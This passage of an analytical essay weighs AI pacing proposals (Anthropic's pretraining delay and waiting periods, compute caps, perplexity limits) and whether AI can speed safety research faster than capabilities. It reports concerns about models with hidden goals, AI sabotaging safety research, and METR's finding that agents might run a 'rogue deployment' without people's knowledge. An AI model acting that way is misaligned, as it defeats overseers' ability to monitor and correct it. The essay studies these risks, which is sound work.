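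Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. They also examined the longer wait that Amodei wants legislators to consider, which would start at 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
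| 14-day wait | AI does all AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI does all AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

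These are medians of wide ranges or results from a single model, so agreement between the rows is weak evidence that any of them is right. Still, the small effects are easy to explain. While pretraining is delayed, Anthropic's researchers keep running smaller experiments, and the training that starts in January can use whatever they have learned. During a waiting period, they keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In September, Amodei hoped that pacing might provide "an extra year or two", but Gould and Bostock point out that the proposed waits would not provide that much time.

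Two or three days is the right figure for somebody who wants to give the whole field of safety research more time, but not for judging whether the delay makes Anthropic's next model safer. Even if AI progress as a whole hardly slows, the security team gets six more weeks to prepare before there are new weights to steal. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspects that Anthropic may have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway, which outsiders can't easily rule out.

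The value of the 14-day wait depends on what people can learn about a model in two weeks. They can run automated tests, but METR spent eleven weeks on its assessment of Anthropic, and the company's practice safety case took six months. A 90-day wait would allow time for something like METR's assessment. Lifland welcomes the shorter wait partly because it lets a company practise the technique. Häggström (2026) is much less impressed. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing to 85 km/h.

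Of the three, only the pause on general releases ends when a safety measure is good enough instead of after a set time. This makes sense for misuse, since better filters directly reduce the danger of a release and testers can measure how well they work. The pause does nothing about a model with hidden goals that Anthropic is already using internally.

### Slowing everyone down

A longer delay needs rivals to take part. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that independent auditors check the figures. A cap would then limit the share they could use to make AI more capable. Larsen and Dean estimate very roughly that a 15% cap from January 2027 would add a year before an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI rapidly improves AI.

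This proposal would also bring safety measures forward, because companies would shift compute from capabilities research to other uses. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises other research, including safety, from 4% to 11%. Safety researchers would have more time and nearly three times as much compute. Larsen and Dean still think a year would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use it to agree on a more lasting arrangement.

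Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that developers agree on common limits and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text and falls as the model improves.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) argues that such limits would help, but less than other proposals. Companies could cheat, for example by training a model that never learns the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text less well, and so score worse, but it could be just as capable in every way that matters. The milestone could also be hard to define. "Catches 90% of planted goals" is measurable, but AuditBench shows how much such a score depends on how researchers planted the goals.

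A deeper disagreement is over how long a delay has to be. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, and he thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this last point without arguing for it. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, try hard to negotiate, and resume slowly if China seemed determined to race regardless.

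Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI researcher Paul Christiano has also called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. If Christiano or Lifland is right about the amount of work left, Anthropic's six weeks are useful mostly as a precedent. If Amodei is right, a series of short delays might be enough, as long as each lets the company finish a particular safeguard.

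### Using AI to do safety research

AI could also help get the safety measures ready sooner by doing the research. Greenblatt estimated how much extra work this might provide before AI overtook the experts. He optimistically assumed a year with AI that triples the pace of research, followed by a year with AI that multiplies it by ten. Those two years would contain 13 years of work, or 11 more than usual. He reduced the extra 11 years to about six to allow for delays in adopting the new systems, safety restrictions and the difficulty of speeding up safety work in particular.

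Six extra years would be very valuable, but about five of them come from the AI that multiplies the pace by ten. Before relying on that AI's work, a company would need good evidence that the AI wasn't sabotaging the safety research. The company would therefore have to write a strong safety case for that system too, earlier and with much less help from AI. Greenblatt thought this could be harder than writing the later case.

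This problem may already have begun. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside leading companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge.

Companies can reduce the problem by giving untrusted AI work that people can easily check, as ARIA plans to do with mathematical proofs. If an AI system finds a way past a misuse classifier, an engineer can confirm it by repeating the attack. But if an AI system reports that another model has no hidden goals, there may be no comparable way to check the report.

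The schedule may also be tighter than Greenblatt assumed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's November estimate for Anthropic was about 2, and METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

If each stage feeds the next, the period of very fast safety research could be short. If the stages with tripled and tenfold research last four months each instead of a year, Greenblatt's method gives less than two extra years. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but gave a personal view and hadn't seen the unredacted report.

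METR's figure is uncertain even for the present. It relies on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that this might change soon.

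### Whether safety speeds up as much as capability

If AI speeds up safety and capabilities research equally, it doesn't change which finishes first. In the example at the start of this section, the audit needs five years and the dangerous AI needs three. If everything goes twice as fast, the audit takes two and a half years and the dangerous AI takes one and a half. The audit is a year late instead of two, but it's still late. To be ready in time, it has to satisfy

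safety speed-up ÷ capability speed-up ≥ years the audit needs ÷ years until the danger

with both times measured at today's pace. Here the right-hand side is 5 ÷ 3, so if capabilities research goes twice as fast, safety research has to go 3.3 times as fast. If it goes only 1.3 times as fast, the audit will be more than two years late, which is worse than if AI had sped up neither.

AI will probably speed up safety research less than capabilities research. Capabilities researchers can often test an idea by training a model and looking at its score, while safety researchers may have to spend much longer deciding whether a result means anything. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, including the time people spend checking the result, and AI reduces everything except the checking to almost nothing. The project then goes five times as fast if checking takes two weeks, but only 1.25 times as fast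 if it takes eight. Greenblatt adds that some security work involves physical tasks or dealing with people, which AI may not speed up much.

But capabilities research depends on large training runs, which take weeks and a great deal of compute however many AI researchers a company has. Writing specifications or attacking a classifier takes much less compute, so plentiful AI labour could help those kinds of safety work more than it helps training.

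The evidence that AI speeds up safety work is mixed. Anthropic's automated attacker has sped up classifier testing by more than METR's estimate of the speedup in capabilities work. AI has also written proofs about real software much faster than experts once could. AuditBench's AI investigator can repeat an audit as often as researchers like, but if the audit is poor, repeating it doesn't make it reliable.

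So far, AI seems to help most with safety measures that were already easy to test. If this continues, misuse classifiers and verified software will improve quickly, while audits for hidden goals fall further behind the models they are meant to examine. A company could respond by having its AI researchers spend more time on the harder problem of how to check an audit.

How much a company's own AI helps safety also depends on how the company allocates its compute. According to Bot Mutiny, METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway, before METR reached a conclusion. Disclosures like those Larsen and Dean propose would fill this gap. If a company spent 64% of its compute on capabilities research and only 4% on all its other research, most of the work its AI researchers did would make the danger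 arrive sooner.
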